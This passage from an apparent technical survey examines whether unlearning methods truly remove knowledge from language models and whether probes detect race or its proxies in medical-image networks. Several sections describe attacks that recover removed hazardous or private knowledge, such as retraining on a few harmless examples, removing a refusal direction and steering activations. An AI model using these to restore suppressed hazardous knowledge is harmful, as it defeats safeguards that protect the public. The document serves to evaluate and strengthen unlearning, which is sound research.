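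### A decoder for every layer

To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues copied the unlearned model's output layer and trained the copy as a decoder that produces the correct answers from an earlier layer's activations. They trained a separate decoder for each layer and kept the rest of the model frozen. Each decoder was trained on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested on the other 20%. For Llama 2 7B, the model in the MUSE experiments, a decoder has about 131 million weights, and there were only 80 news questions to train it on.

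On TOFU, for almost every unlearning method, the decoders recovered more forgotten facts than the model's own answers revealed. On MUSE, one task was to continue news articles word for word. After unlearning with NPO or the more robust SURE and SAM, the models' overlap with the real articles fell from 56.3 to between 0 and 0.3, but decoders at several layers still recovered a significant amount of the text. When the task was to answer questions about the news, decoders in the final layers outscored the models' own answers. The models had not forgotten much here, though, as their scores fell only from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4.

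RMU's results on WMDP's biology questions depended on the kind of test. On the usual multiple-choice test, RMU seemed to remove the most knowledge, with 31.2% correct answers compared with 41.6% for SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, and 42.5% for NPO. Earlier linear probes, which also selected from given answers, had detected little hazardous knowledge in the hidden layers of the RMU model. But the new decoders recovered substantially more from RMU than from the other methods.

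Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that a multiple-choice probe only compares a few candidate tokens at one position, so an unlearning method can defeat it by disturbing their ranking. A decoder that writes out an answer can use more information, because each token it produces goes back through the network. The decoder is linear, so its advantage comes from the task and not from a more flexible probe. The scoring may also contribute to the difference, because a language model graded the written answers from 1 to 4 and could give credit for partial knowledge, which a multiple-choice test does not.

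### Training against the decoders

The researchers then developed an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model to resist such decoders. It repeatedly trains decoders at four layers to recover the forget set, and adjusts the model so that even the best decoders do badly:

minimise L_forget + αL_retain − (β/4)L_probe

L_forget is the NPO loss, L_retain measures errors on the retain set, and L_probe is the total loss of the four decoders. α and β balance these three losses.

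This resembles the adversarial training that left authors' race readable to a fresh probe in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. The most informative tests are therefore those that PARS did not train against. In one of them, the researchers trained the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set and measured how much came back. Lower scores mean less leakage:

| Method | TOFU: before / after | News text: before / after | News questions: before / after |
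|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 18.6 / 20.4 | 0.3 / 41.5 | 41.3 / 50.1 |
| SAM | not tested | 0.0 / 41.3 | 42.3 / 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 / 20.4 | 0.9 / 26.8 | 40.1 / 45.3 |

PARS made news articles harder to recover, but on TOFU it only matched NPO. The paper overstates some of its results. It reports "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, although the score was 13.0, and reductions of 61% and 19% relative to SAM on the two news tasks, although its table gives 35% and 10%. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question, leakage was 73.7 with PARS, compared with 84.3 before unlearning. PARS also added about two hours to training.

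On TOFU, PARS lowered a standard measure of memorisation from −1.8 to −104.6, while the other methods stayed between −3.1 and −6.3. Although the paper treats lower values as better, such an extreme value could itself reveal what the developer deleted, because a model that had never seen the TOFU authors would probably not assign such a low probability to text about them.

### Traces shared by the old and new models

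In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer to detect from the activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. The probes could still do so after all the major unlearning methods they tried, on both TOFU and MUSE.

They then split the information about membership, Y, between the activations of the original model, B, and those of the unlearned model, U:

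I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

A further part, called synergy, is available only from both sets of activations together. Goel and colleagues call the information unique to B "unlearned knowledge" and the shared, or redundant, information "residual knowledge".

These equations have too many unknowns to determine the parts, so the researchers estimate the shared part separately. They train two logistic regression probes to predict membership, Y, one from each model's final hidden layer, and add a penalty when the probes give different predictions for the same text. They estimate the shared information as the entropy of Y minus the probes' average cross-entropy. If membership can be predicted only from the original model, the probes can give matching predictions only if those predictions don't depend on membership, and the estimate is zero.

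For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, they report these amounts in bits:

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

By the first equation, the sum is the information in the original model. The sum should be the same in every row because all the methods started from the same model. It ranges from 0.63 to 0.89, so the estimates are too inconsistent to support precise comparisons between methods.

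The researchers also tested whether residual knowledge predicts how easily an attacker can restore forgotten content. One attack trains the model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes a direction in its activations that is linked to refusing questions about that content. Across the three model families, the reported correlations with residual knowledge were 0.60 to 0.71 for the training attack and 0.45 to 0.56 for the activation attack. A standard membership test based on token probabilities had weaker correlations, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively. However, low residual knowledge is not a reliable sign of safety. RMU left the least residual knowledge in this audit, but free-form decoders recovered the most from models treated with it, and it is among the easiest methods to reverse by retraining.

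### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

A probe examines activations for particular inputs, but a deletion request concerns the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) consider a fact removed if the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way had the fact been different. For example, if unlearning removes the World Health Organization's founding year, 1948, the weights should not differ predictably from what they would have been had the year been 1949.

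To test this, researchers collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and train the model to forget all of them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and ask it about the rest. If it answers correctly, those facts must still have been in the weights, because the retraining did not supply them.

Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from ordinary pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tested, as long as the model still performed well on other tasks. To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, they taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The suppressed birthdays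 therefore had to still be in the unchanged first half. Accuracy on them was 35% after suppression and 83% after retraining.

The results differed when the model learned the facts through extra training instead of pretraining. For random birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. Guessing among four options gives a rate of at least 25%, so these two methods left little for the test to detect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes knowledge added by extra training as separate from pretraining knowledge and easier to control. TOFU and MUSE add their facts through extra training, so they may make unlearning look more effective than it would be in practice.

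A failure to recover the facts does not prove that they were removed either. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact could be hidden in a different place in the model, so that restoring some would not restore the others. A damaged model may also be unable to relearn anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Some other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

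Newer methods make forgotten knowledge harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that had forgotten equally well before retraining and finds that less knowledge consistently returns with its method. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a new method also slowed relearning on TOFU, but it fell short of a model trained without the forgotten authors.

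### The model that never saw the data

All of these tests except steering and prompting give the model or the probe further training, which could itself supply the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the new questions rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recall, so the questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess.

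The right comparison is therefore a model that has never seen the forgotten data but is otherwise the same, and that receives the same test. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, made this comparison on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each model further, either on the retained authors alone or on a mixture of retained and forgotten ones. The scores measure how readily each model then reproduced the forgotten answers:

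| Model | Before | After training on retained authors | After training on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Pruning | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |

The same training taught the never-trained model almost nothing, so most of what the unlearned models recovered must have survived unlearning. Pruning, the researchers' own method, deletes weights that matter more for the forgotten authors than for the retained ones. It limited the recovery but lowered the model's general score to 0.494, compared with 0.596 for the never-trained model.

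The other studies made this comparison only in part or not at all:

| Study | Comparison with a never-trained model |
|---|---|
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | None |
| Goel and colleagues | On TOFU, but not on MUSE |
| Deeb and Roger | For random birthdays, but not for pretraining knowledge |

Deeb and Roger's comparison supports the method. A model that had never seen the random birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because 31.2% is the best result from several training settings, picking the highest could alone explain part of the difference. The result does not show that their historical events or hazardous facts are as hard to guess from one another as the birthdays are.

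A membership probe could succeed because the forgotten texts differ from the others in topic or style, much as the probe in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* could pick out a class that the network had never trained on. On TOFU, Goel and colleagues found only 0.002 to 0.003 bits of residual knowledge in models trained without the forgotten authors, which counts against this explanation. It remains unclear what the probe detects in the original model, because their worked examples contrast forgotten authors with retained ones, and that model had trained on both. On MUSE, where the texts are more likely to differ in topic or style, that difference could account for the reported residual knowledge.

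The gap matters most for Reisizadeh and colleagues, who compare a decoder trained on most of the forget set with an output layer that received no such training. The decoder might do better even if the model had never been trained on the data. It could learn how answers in the test are usually phrased or which ones are common, and it could also draw on related knowledge. For example, the press widely reported Elton John and David Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005, so a model could date the stag party to 2005 without having been trained on the article.

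With the missing comparison, one could estimate how much of the forgotten knowledge remains:

share remaining = (unlearned − never trained) / (original − never trained)

Suppose decoders score 50 on the original model, 40 on the unlearned model and 30 on a model never trained on the forgotten material. The original scores 20 points above the never-trained model and the unlearned model scores 10 above it, so half of the knowledge remains. If the unlearned model's own answers score 15, comparing 40 with 15 would greatly exaggerate the hidden knowledge. Including a never-trained model would have been feasible for TOFU, since it only requires training a model on the retained authors and fitting the same decoders. For MUSE, plain Llama 2 would be a reasonable substitute, because it came out in July 2023 and the news questions are based on later articles. Until someone makes this comparison, the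 decoder results show that forgotten answers can be produced from hidden layers, but not how much of this ability survived the unlearning.

Producing a comparison model that never learned a piece of pretraining knowledge would require repeating the pretraining. The most convincing evidence about such knowledge comes from tests that give the model very little information. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just five harmless examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%, and so few examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology. But the apparent recovery can depend on how the model answers. When Feng and colleagues ran similar attacks, accuracy returned to about its original level if the model chose a letter, but not if they compared the probabilities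 of the full answers, particularly after NPO.

Researchers can also test an unlearned model without retraining it. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of TOFU's authors. They made a second copy of the model forget other authors and calculated how this changed the average activations at each layer. Subtracting that change from the first model's activations restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5 7B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. These are best cases, because the researchers used the forgotten questions to choose the strength of the edit. But they calculated its direction without any data about the two authors, so the direction could not have supplied the answers. Random directions of the same strength restored much less.

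## Is it the attribute that is read, or something that goes with it?

A probe may predict race accurately only because the racial groups in the data differ in age, illness or how hospitals X-rayed them, just as a decoder may predict a forgotten date from related facts.

### Testing suspected proxies one at a time

The networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained to recognise race from chest X-rays identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. On images from a different hospital than the training data, the AUROC was still 0.96 to 0.98. Other networks recognised race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. Radiologists know of no visible sign of race in such images, so the researchers looked for features that might stand in for it. They measured how well some of these predict race without the image:

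| Possible proxy | AUROC from the proxy alone | AUROC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 | 0.97–0.99 |

They also held some proxies constant. The AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass index, and 0.95 for Black patients among those whose X-rays showed no disease. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include the bones, left it at 0.96. One ninth of an image was usually almost as informative as the whole. Networks recognised race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

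These tests show that none of the listed features, as the hospitals recorded them, explains the result by itself. They cannot rule out unlisted features or more detailed versions of the listed ones. For example, body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray also shows how fat and muscle are distributed.

They also do not rule out a combination of many weak proxies. If the proxies are independent and normally distributed within each group, with equal spread, about 45 proxies, each as informative as the disease labels, would together give an AUROC of 0.97. About 220 proxies as weak as body-mass index would give the same result. The model in the last row of the table combined only four kinds of information. The paper's abstract says that race detection is not due to proxies, but its discussion says that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

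The AUROC dropped to 0.75 when the network was trained on data with the same distribution of diseases in each racial group. The main text does not discuss this drop. It could mean that the network had used disease as a proxy for race more than the other tests suggest, or that balancing the groups left too few images for training.

### Proxies that turned up later

In the 2022 tests, the average brightness of different tissues predicted race no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, used a more detailed measure of brightness, the share of an image's pixels that had each of 255 shades of grey. This measure discards all information about where the pixels are. From these shares alone, their best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77.

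The shares can reflect both a patient's build and the machine's settings. To control for the settings, the researchers used images from one model of scanner, at one voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. Networks given the full images still recognised race with an AUROC of 0.99, so these settings cannot be the main explanation.

Other aspects of how hospitals take and process X-rays do seem to matter. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found such effects in two widely used datasets and attributed them partly to biases in the original clinical data. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the view (the direction in which the rays pass through the chest) as a major contributor. Hospitals often use a different view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the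 view can carry information about a patient's condition and care. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that two of their datasets came from places that imaged all patients in the same way, "presumably independently of race". The later findings cast doubt on that assumption.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, go further and conclude that models distinguish racial groups by how the images were acquired rather than by anatomy. Their system uses language models to describe how two sets of X-rays differ. Its top description was right for only 47% of the pairs in their benchmark, so its output is weak support for such a broad claim.

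### Changing how strongly a proxy goes with race

Researchers can create a proxy instead of looking for one in existing data. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, did this with echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). They built training sets in which race and sex were correlated to a chosen degree. At 80%, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. They did the same with age.

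As they varied these links, the AUROC for telling White patients from others ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. With the strongest link, it was about as high as the AUROC for predicting sex or age. A network that detects sex can use it to predict race only if race and sex are also correlated among the test patients. When the task was to predict sex or age, linking race to either made little difference, and the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. The videos evidently contained little information about race itself, so the networks relied on whatever was correlated with it.

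The same need not be true of chest X-rays, where race is much easier to predict. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) tested a network trained to recognise race on different mixes of patients. At one extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women, and at the other the sexes were reversed. The AUROC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 between the two. A similar experiment with age lowered it from 0.93 to 0.85. The researchers conclude that race prediction may depend primarily on such confounders. Their figures suggest that it does not depend primarily on sex or age, because the AUROC of a network that detected only sex would have fallen from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

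All of these networks learned to predict race directly. Sutariya and Petersen instead trained a network to detect diseases, froze it and trained a classifier to predict race from its activations. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.64, although the images contain enough information for scores above 0.95. Every disease was equally common in each racial group in the test, so differences in disease rates are unlikely to explain the score.

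They then repeated the training with images cropped to a box around the lungs. On X-rays from another hospital, this lowered the AUROC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected disease detection. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUROC for race to 0.57, but also lowered that for disease from 0.74 to 0.70. On images from the original hospital, neither change affected the AUROC for race much. Some of what the classifier used at the second hospital therefore seems to have come from outside the lungs.

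### Why a probe uses correlated features it does not need

A probe will probably use a feature correlated with the attribute if doing so makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use such a feature even when doing so cannot make it more accurate.

Their proof concerns maximum-margin probes. If a flat boundary can separate two groups perfectly, many slightly different boundaries usually can too. A maximum-margin probe uses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same boundary if trained long enough.

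Kumar and colleagues analyse a probe under the most favourable conditions, where some activations depend only on the attribute, others depend only on the network's main task, and the attribute's activations alone can separate the groups perfectly. Their lemma concerns the examples closest to the best boundary that uses only the attribute's activations. By their lemma, if the task activations also separate the groups among these examples, the maximum-margin probe will give the task activations some weight.

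To see why, start from the boundary that ignores the task activations and tilt it by giving them a small weight ε. The task activations of the closest examples point to the correct group, so the tilt increases these examples' distance from the boundary by an amount proportional to ε. Other examples may end up closer, but they started farther away, so a small enough tilt does not make them the new closest ones. The added weight also lengthens the weight vector, which reduces all distances, but only in proportion to ε². The margin therefore grows for a small tilt, so the original boundary did not have the largest possible margin.

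Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with two activations, one for gender and one for profession. The following numbers are invented. Nurses have a profession value of 0.5 and surgeons −0.5. Most people have a gender value of 2 (women) or −2 (men), but some female nurses have a value of 1 and some male surgeons −1.

The sign of the gender value identifies everyone's gender, with a margin of 1. But the people closest to the boundary are women who are nurses and men who are surgeons, so profession separates them too. The maximum-margin probe therefore computes

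gender value + 0.5 × profession value

Its margin is about 1.12, and it is no more accurate than a probe that uses gender alone.

The tilt causes trouble when a developer uses the probe to remove gender. INLP, which deletes the direction a probe uses and then repeats the process, would now delete a mixture of gender and profession. After one round, the profession values change as follows:

| Person | Gender value before | Profession value before | Profession value after |
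|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Man, nurse | −2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Woman, surgeon | 2 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Man, surgeon | −2 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

Before the deletion, a classifier that used only the sign of the profession value treated women and men alike. Afterwards, the same classifier mistakes the female nurse for a surgeon and the male surgeon for a nurse, so the attempt to remove gender has made the classifier depend on it. Kumar and colleagues also prove that further rounds of deletion keep shrinking the activations and can eventually destroy all the information in them.

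### What happened in the experiments

To test this on language models, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that did not use the attribute. They trained each one only on examples with the same value of the attribute, so that it could not learn the difference. Removing the attribute with INLP should then leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. One classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Two others classified tweets, one by sentiment and one by whether they mentioned another user, and the attributes were the author's race and gender. A fourth detected number words in artificial sentences, and the attribute was sentence length.

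The researchers varied how often the attribute and the task label agreed in the data they gave to INLP. The two were uncorrelated if they agreed in exactly half the cases. Whenever they were correlated, repeated rounds of INLP reduced the contradiction classifier to chance accuracy and the two tweet classifiers to less than 60% accuracy.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement in the artificial sentences, at the point where the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. These results also undermine tests that delete an attribute with INLP and treat a drop in accuracy as proof that the model used the attribute, because accuracy also dropped here in models that did not use it.

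Adversarial training also left the attribute in place. In the contradiction task, a probe's accuracy for negation words levelled off near the rate at which negation and contradiction agreed, and never fell to 50%. Some of this accuracy is unavoidable, because if two labels agree in 80% of cases, anyone who can predict one can guess the other with 80% accuracy. But a score of 80% doesn't prove that the attribute can be predicted only in this indirect way.

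An INLP author has replied that such constructions certainly exist, but that the methods work in practice and researchers can check how robust the deleted directions are. The experiments support this reply only in part. The damage to the three real-world classifiers depended on a correlation, so INLP may work well for an attribute that is nearly unrelated to the task. But gender is related to profession, and race to many diagnoses. Real groups can also rarely be separated without error, and correlated features then make a probe more accurate, so it is more likely to use them.

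### Giving the probe the correlate

Kumar and colleagues get a cleaner probe by training it only on examples with the same task label. The probe then cannot rely on the label to distinguish the groups, but much of the data goes unused.

*Conditional probing* can keep all the data by giving both probes the suspected correlate as a baseline. In the language model RoBERTa, subtracting a baseline's score suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. But when both probes also received the vectors for the individual words, the results showed that only the information available from the words alone had faded, and that the information those vectors lack persists into deeper layers.

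For a probe that predicts race from a network's activations on X-rays, the baseline could contain each patient's age, diagnoses and X-ray view. If adding the activations does not improve the baseline's predictions, the probe has found no information about race beyond what these variables provide. If adding them does help, the probe may still be relying on a proxy. The records may show only whether a patient has a disease, while the activations also reflect how severe it is. If severity differs between racial groups, the activations will improve the predictions even though the baseline includes the disease. Researchers also cannot include a correlate that nobody recorded.

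### What the diagnosis already reveals

Suppose a hospital shares embeddings of its X-rays so that a partner can detect a disease. The partner might also infer a sensitive attribute in one of two ways, which He and colleagues call imputation and conditional leakage. Imputation uses only the association between the attribute and the disease, so it requires only the diagnosis. Conditional leakage is what the embeddings reveal about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. If the partner is allowed to learn the diagnosis, only conditional leakage goes beyond what the hospital agreed to disclose.

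Let W be 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others, and let Z be 1 for members of the sensitive group and 0 for everyone else. Someone who knows only W can predict Z with an AUROC of at most

½ + |β|/2, where β = p(W = 1 | Z = 1) − p(W = 1 | Z = 0)

If 70% of the group and 30% of the others have the disease, β is 0.4 and the limit is 0.70. When one member and one non-member are drawn at random, the probability that only the member has the disease is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the diagnosis then ranks the pair correctly. The probability that both or neither have it is 0.42, and a guess is then right half the time. The probability of ranking the pair correctly is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

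An AUROC above 0.70 therefore proves that the embeddings leak information beyond the diagnosis. A lower AUROC does not rule this out, because the embeddings may contain other information that the attacker has not used well.

### Why removing the group difference can expose the group

The same numbers show how an attempt to remove an attribute can reveal it. Imagine a score that equals W exactly, and thus reveals nothing about Z beyond the diagnosis. Its average is 0.7 in the sensitive group and 0.3 among the others. A developer who wants equal averages could subtract 0.4 from the score of every group member, which gives W − 0.4Z:

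| | With the disease | Without the disease | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive group | 0.6 (70% of members) | −0.4 (30%) | 0.3 |
| Others | 1.0 (30% of non-members) | 0.0 (70%) | 0.3 |

The averages are now equal, and ranking patients by this score predicts membership with an AUROC of 0.49, close to guessing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, members always score 0.4 less than the others, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can identify every member. Each of the four scores also belongs to only one combination of group and diagnosis, so a nonlinear probe could learn to read both even without being given the diagnosis.

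He and colleagues prove that every linear score faces this conflict. Suppose that a score does not leak on average within a diagnosis, so that its average is g₁ for everyone with the disease and g₀ for everyone without it, whatever their group. The averages of the two groups then differ by

β(g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness, which LEACE provides on the data used to fit it, requires this difference to be zero. If the disease is more common in one group, β is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, which means the score's average is the same for sick and healthy patients. A linear score that still distinguishes them on average must therefore differ between the groups within at least one diagnosis.

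The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. Even if the erased embeddings are statistically independent of the attribute, they must either contain information about it among patients with the same diagnosis or lose all information about the disease.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE, called TC-LEACE, that removes the differences within each diagnosis and leaves the rest.

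TC-LEACE uses the same formula as LEACE except for P, the matrix that selects what to subtract. LEACE subtracts the component along the direction that correlates with the attribute among all patients. TC-LEACE finds one such direction among patients with the disease and another among those without it, and subtracts the components along both.

On the data used to fit TC-LEACE, the two groups then have the same average activations within each diagnosis. Their overall averages still differ by as much as the diagnosis alone would imply. In the example above, TC-LEACE would leave the original score W unchanged. Fitting TC-LEACE requires patients whose diagnosis and attribute are both known, but it can then be applied to new patients without knowing either.

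The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has received invasive treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUROC of up to 0.886. The researchers used embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They trained all probes on patients other than those in the test, and obtained these AUROCs:

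| What the probe predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the AUROC for a tube is still 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the score for all patients, which is below 0.886, might conclude that the embeddings reveal no more than the diagnosis. TC-LEACE also looks worse than LEACE in the first row, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis. The difference in that row comes from the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway.

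TC-LEACE preserves the permitted task better than LEACE. LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and TC-LEACE by only 0.042. Most of LEACE's loss came from comparisons between patients with and without tubes. After LEACE, the probe was worst at recognising cases that doctors had already treated with a tube. It distinguished these from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube at an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a pneumothorax without a tube. TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE among patients without tubes, at 0.85 compared with 0.81, so its advantage does not come only from letting the probe use tubes as a clue.

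Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE offers much privacy, because most of the remaining leakage is nonlinear. To isolate the leakage caused by the conflict, the researchers fitted both erasers to the embeddings the hospital would release. Logistic regression then predicted tubes within the two diagnosis groups with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The conflict therefore causes some leakage, but it explains only a small part of the 0.771.

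A third method made the leakage worse. It subtracts the average difference between the groups using each patient's actual attribute, as in the W − 0.4Z example. Across three networks, it raised a small neural network's AUROC for tubes within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original embeddings.

The chest-tube results come from a single pair of labels, and each test set contained only 34 images of patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using four image networks. In each pair, one attribute, such as smiling, served as the permitted task and the other, such as high cheekbones, as the sensitive attribute. After LEACE, the AUROC for the sensitive attribute among people with the same value of the permitted one was still 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the remaining information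 was again nonlinear. With embeddings from the CLIP network, logistic regression reached only 0.58 on average, and 0.62 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

In that third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons across groups. For weakly associated pairs, it was no better or slightly worse, partly because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE is therefore mainly worth considering when the attribute and the task are closely related.

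## When does an intervention show that the model uses the attribute?

Even if a probe detects race itself and not a correlate, the network's diagnoses may not depend on race. Researchers test whether they do by editing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes. The result can mislead. The output may stay the same because the edit missed the encoding that the network uses, or it may change only because the edit pushed the network into a state that no real input would produce.

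### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs from the full collection. They then froze all the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

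In one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the mixed pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the accuracy above 50% came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Tense may also have varied a little in the past-tense pairs, because the automatic method for sorting them agreed with the original tense labels only 89% of the time.

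An artificial task removed these doubts. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the right answer depended only on whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well and encoded less about the c, so the larger ones may have encoded it only because they had spare capacity.

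These experiments show that the task did not require the property. A network can still learn from its training examples to use a property it doesn't need, and the probe would not reveal this. With the strings, a researcher could test for this by adding a c and running the network again, but for a patient's race, the researcher has to make the edit inside the network.

### Deleting the attribute

If a model uses an attribute for a task, it should do worse when the attribute is missing from its activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

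1. Train a linear probe to check that the attribute is decodable at the chosen layer.
2. Delete it with INLP, until a new linear probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.
3. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the model and measure its performance on the main task.
4. Repeat this after deleting the same number of random directions. If that does as much harm, there is no evidence that the model used the attribute.
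5. Add the true value of the attribute to the altered activations and retrain the model's output step. If performance does not recover, the deletion also removed something else.

They applied the procedure to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations for each token. The main task was to predict a word visible in the input, and BERT was right 94% of the time before any deletion.

| Property of the word | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
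|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell where phrases began and ended, but deleting this information did no harm. Deleting grammatical relations, the property on which probes scored lowest, did the most damage. But deleting 738 random directions was almost as harmful, so little of that damage can count as evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

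Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance. The paper prints the rank correlation as 8.5, which is impossible because correlations range from −1 to 1. The figures in its table give −0.09. With only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, so this result can't rule out a strong link in general. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can encode something without using it at that point.

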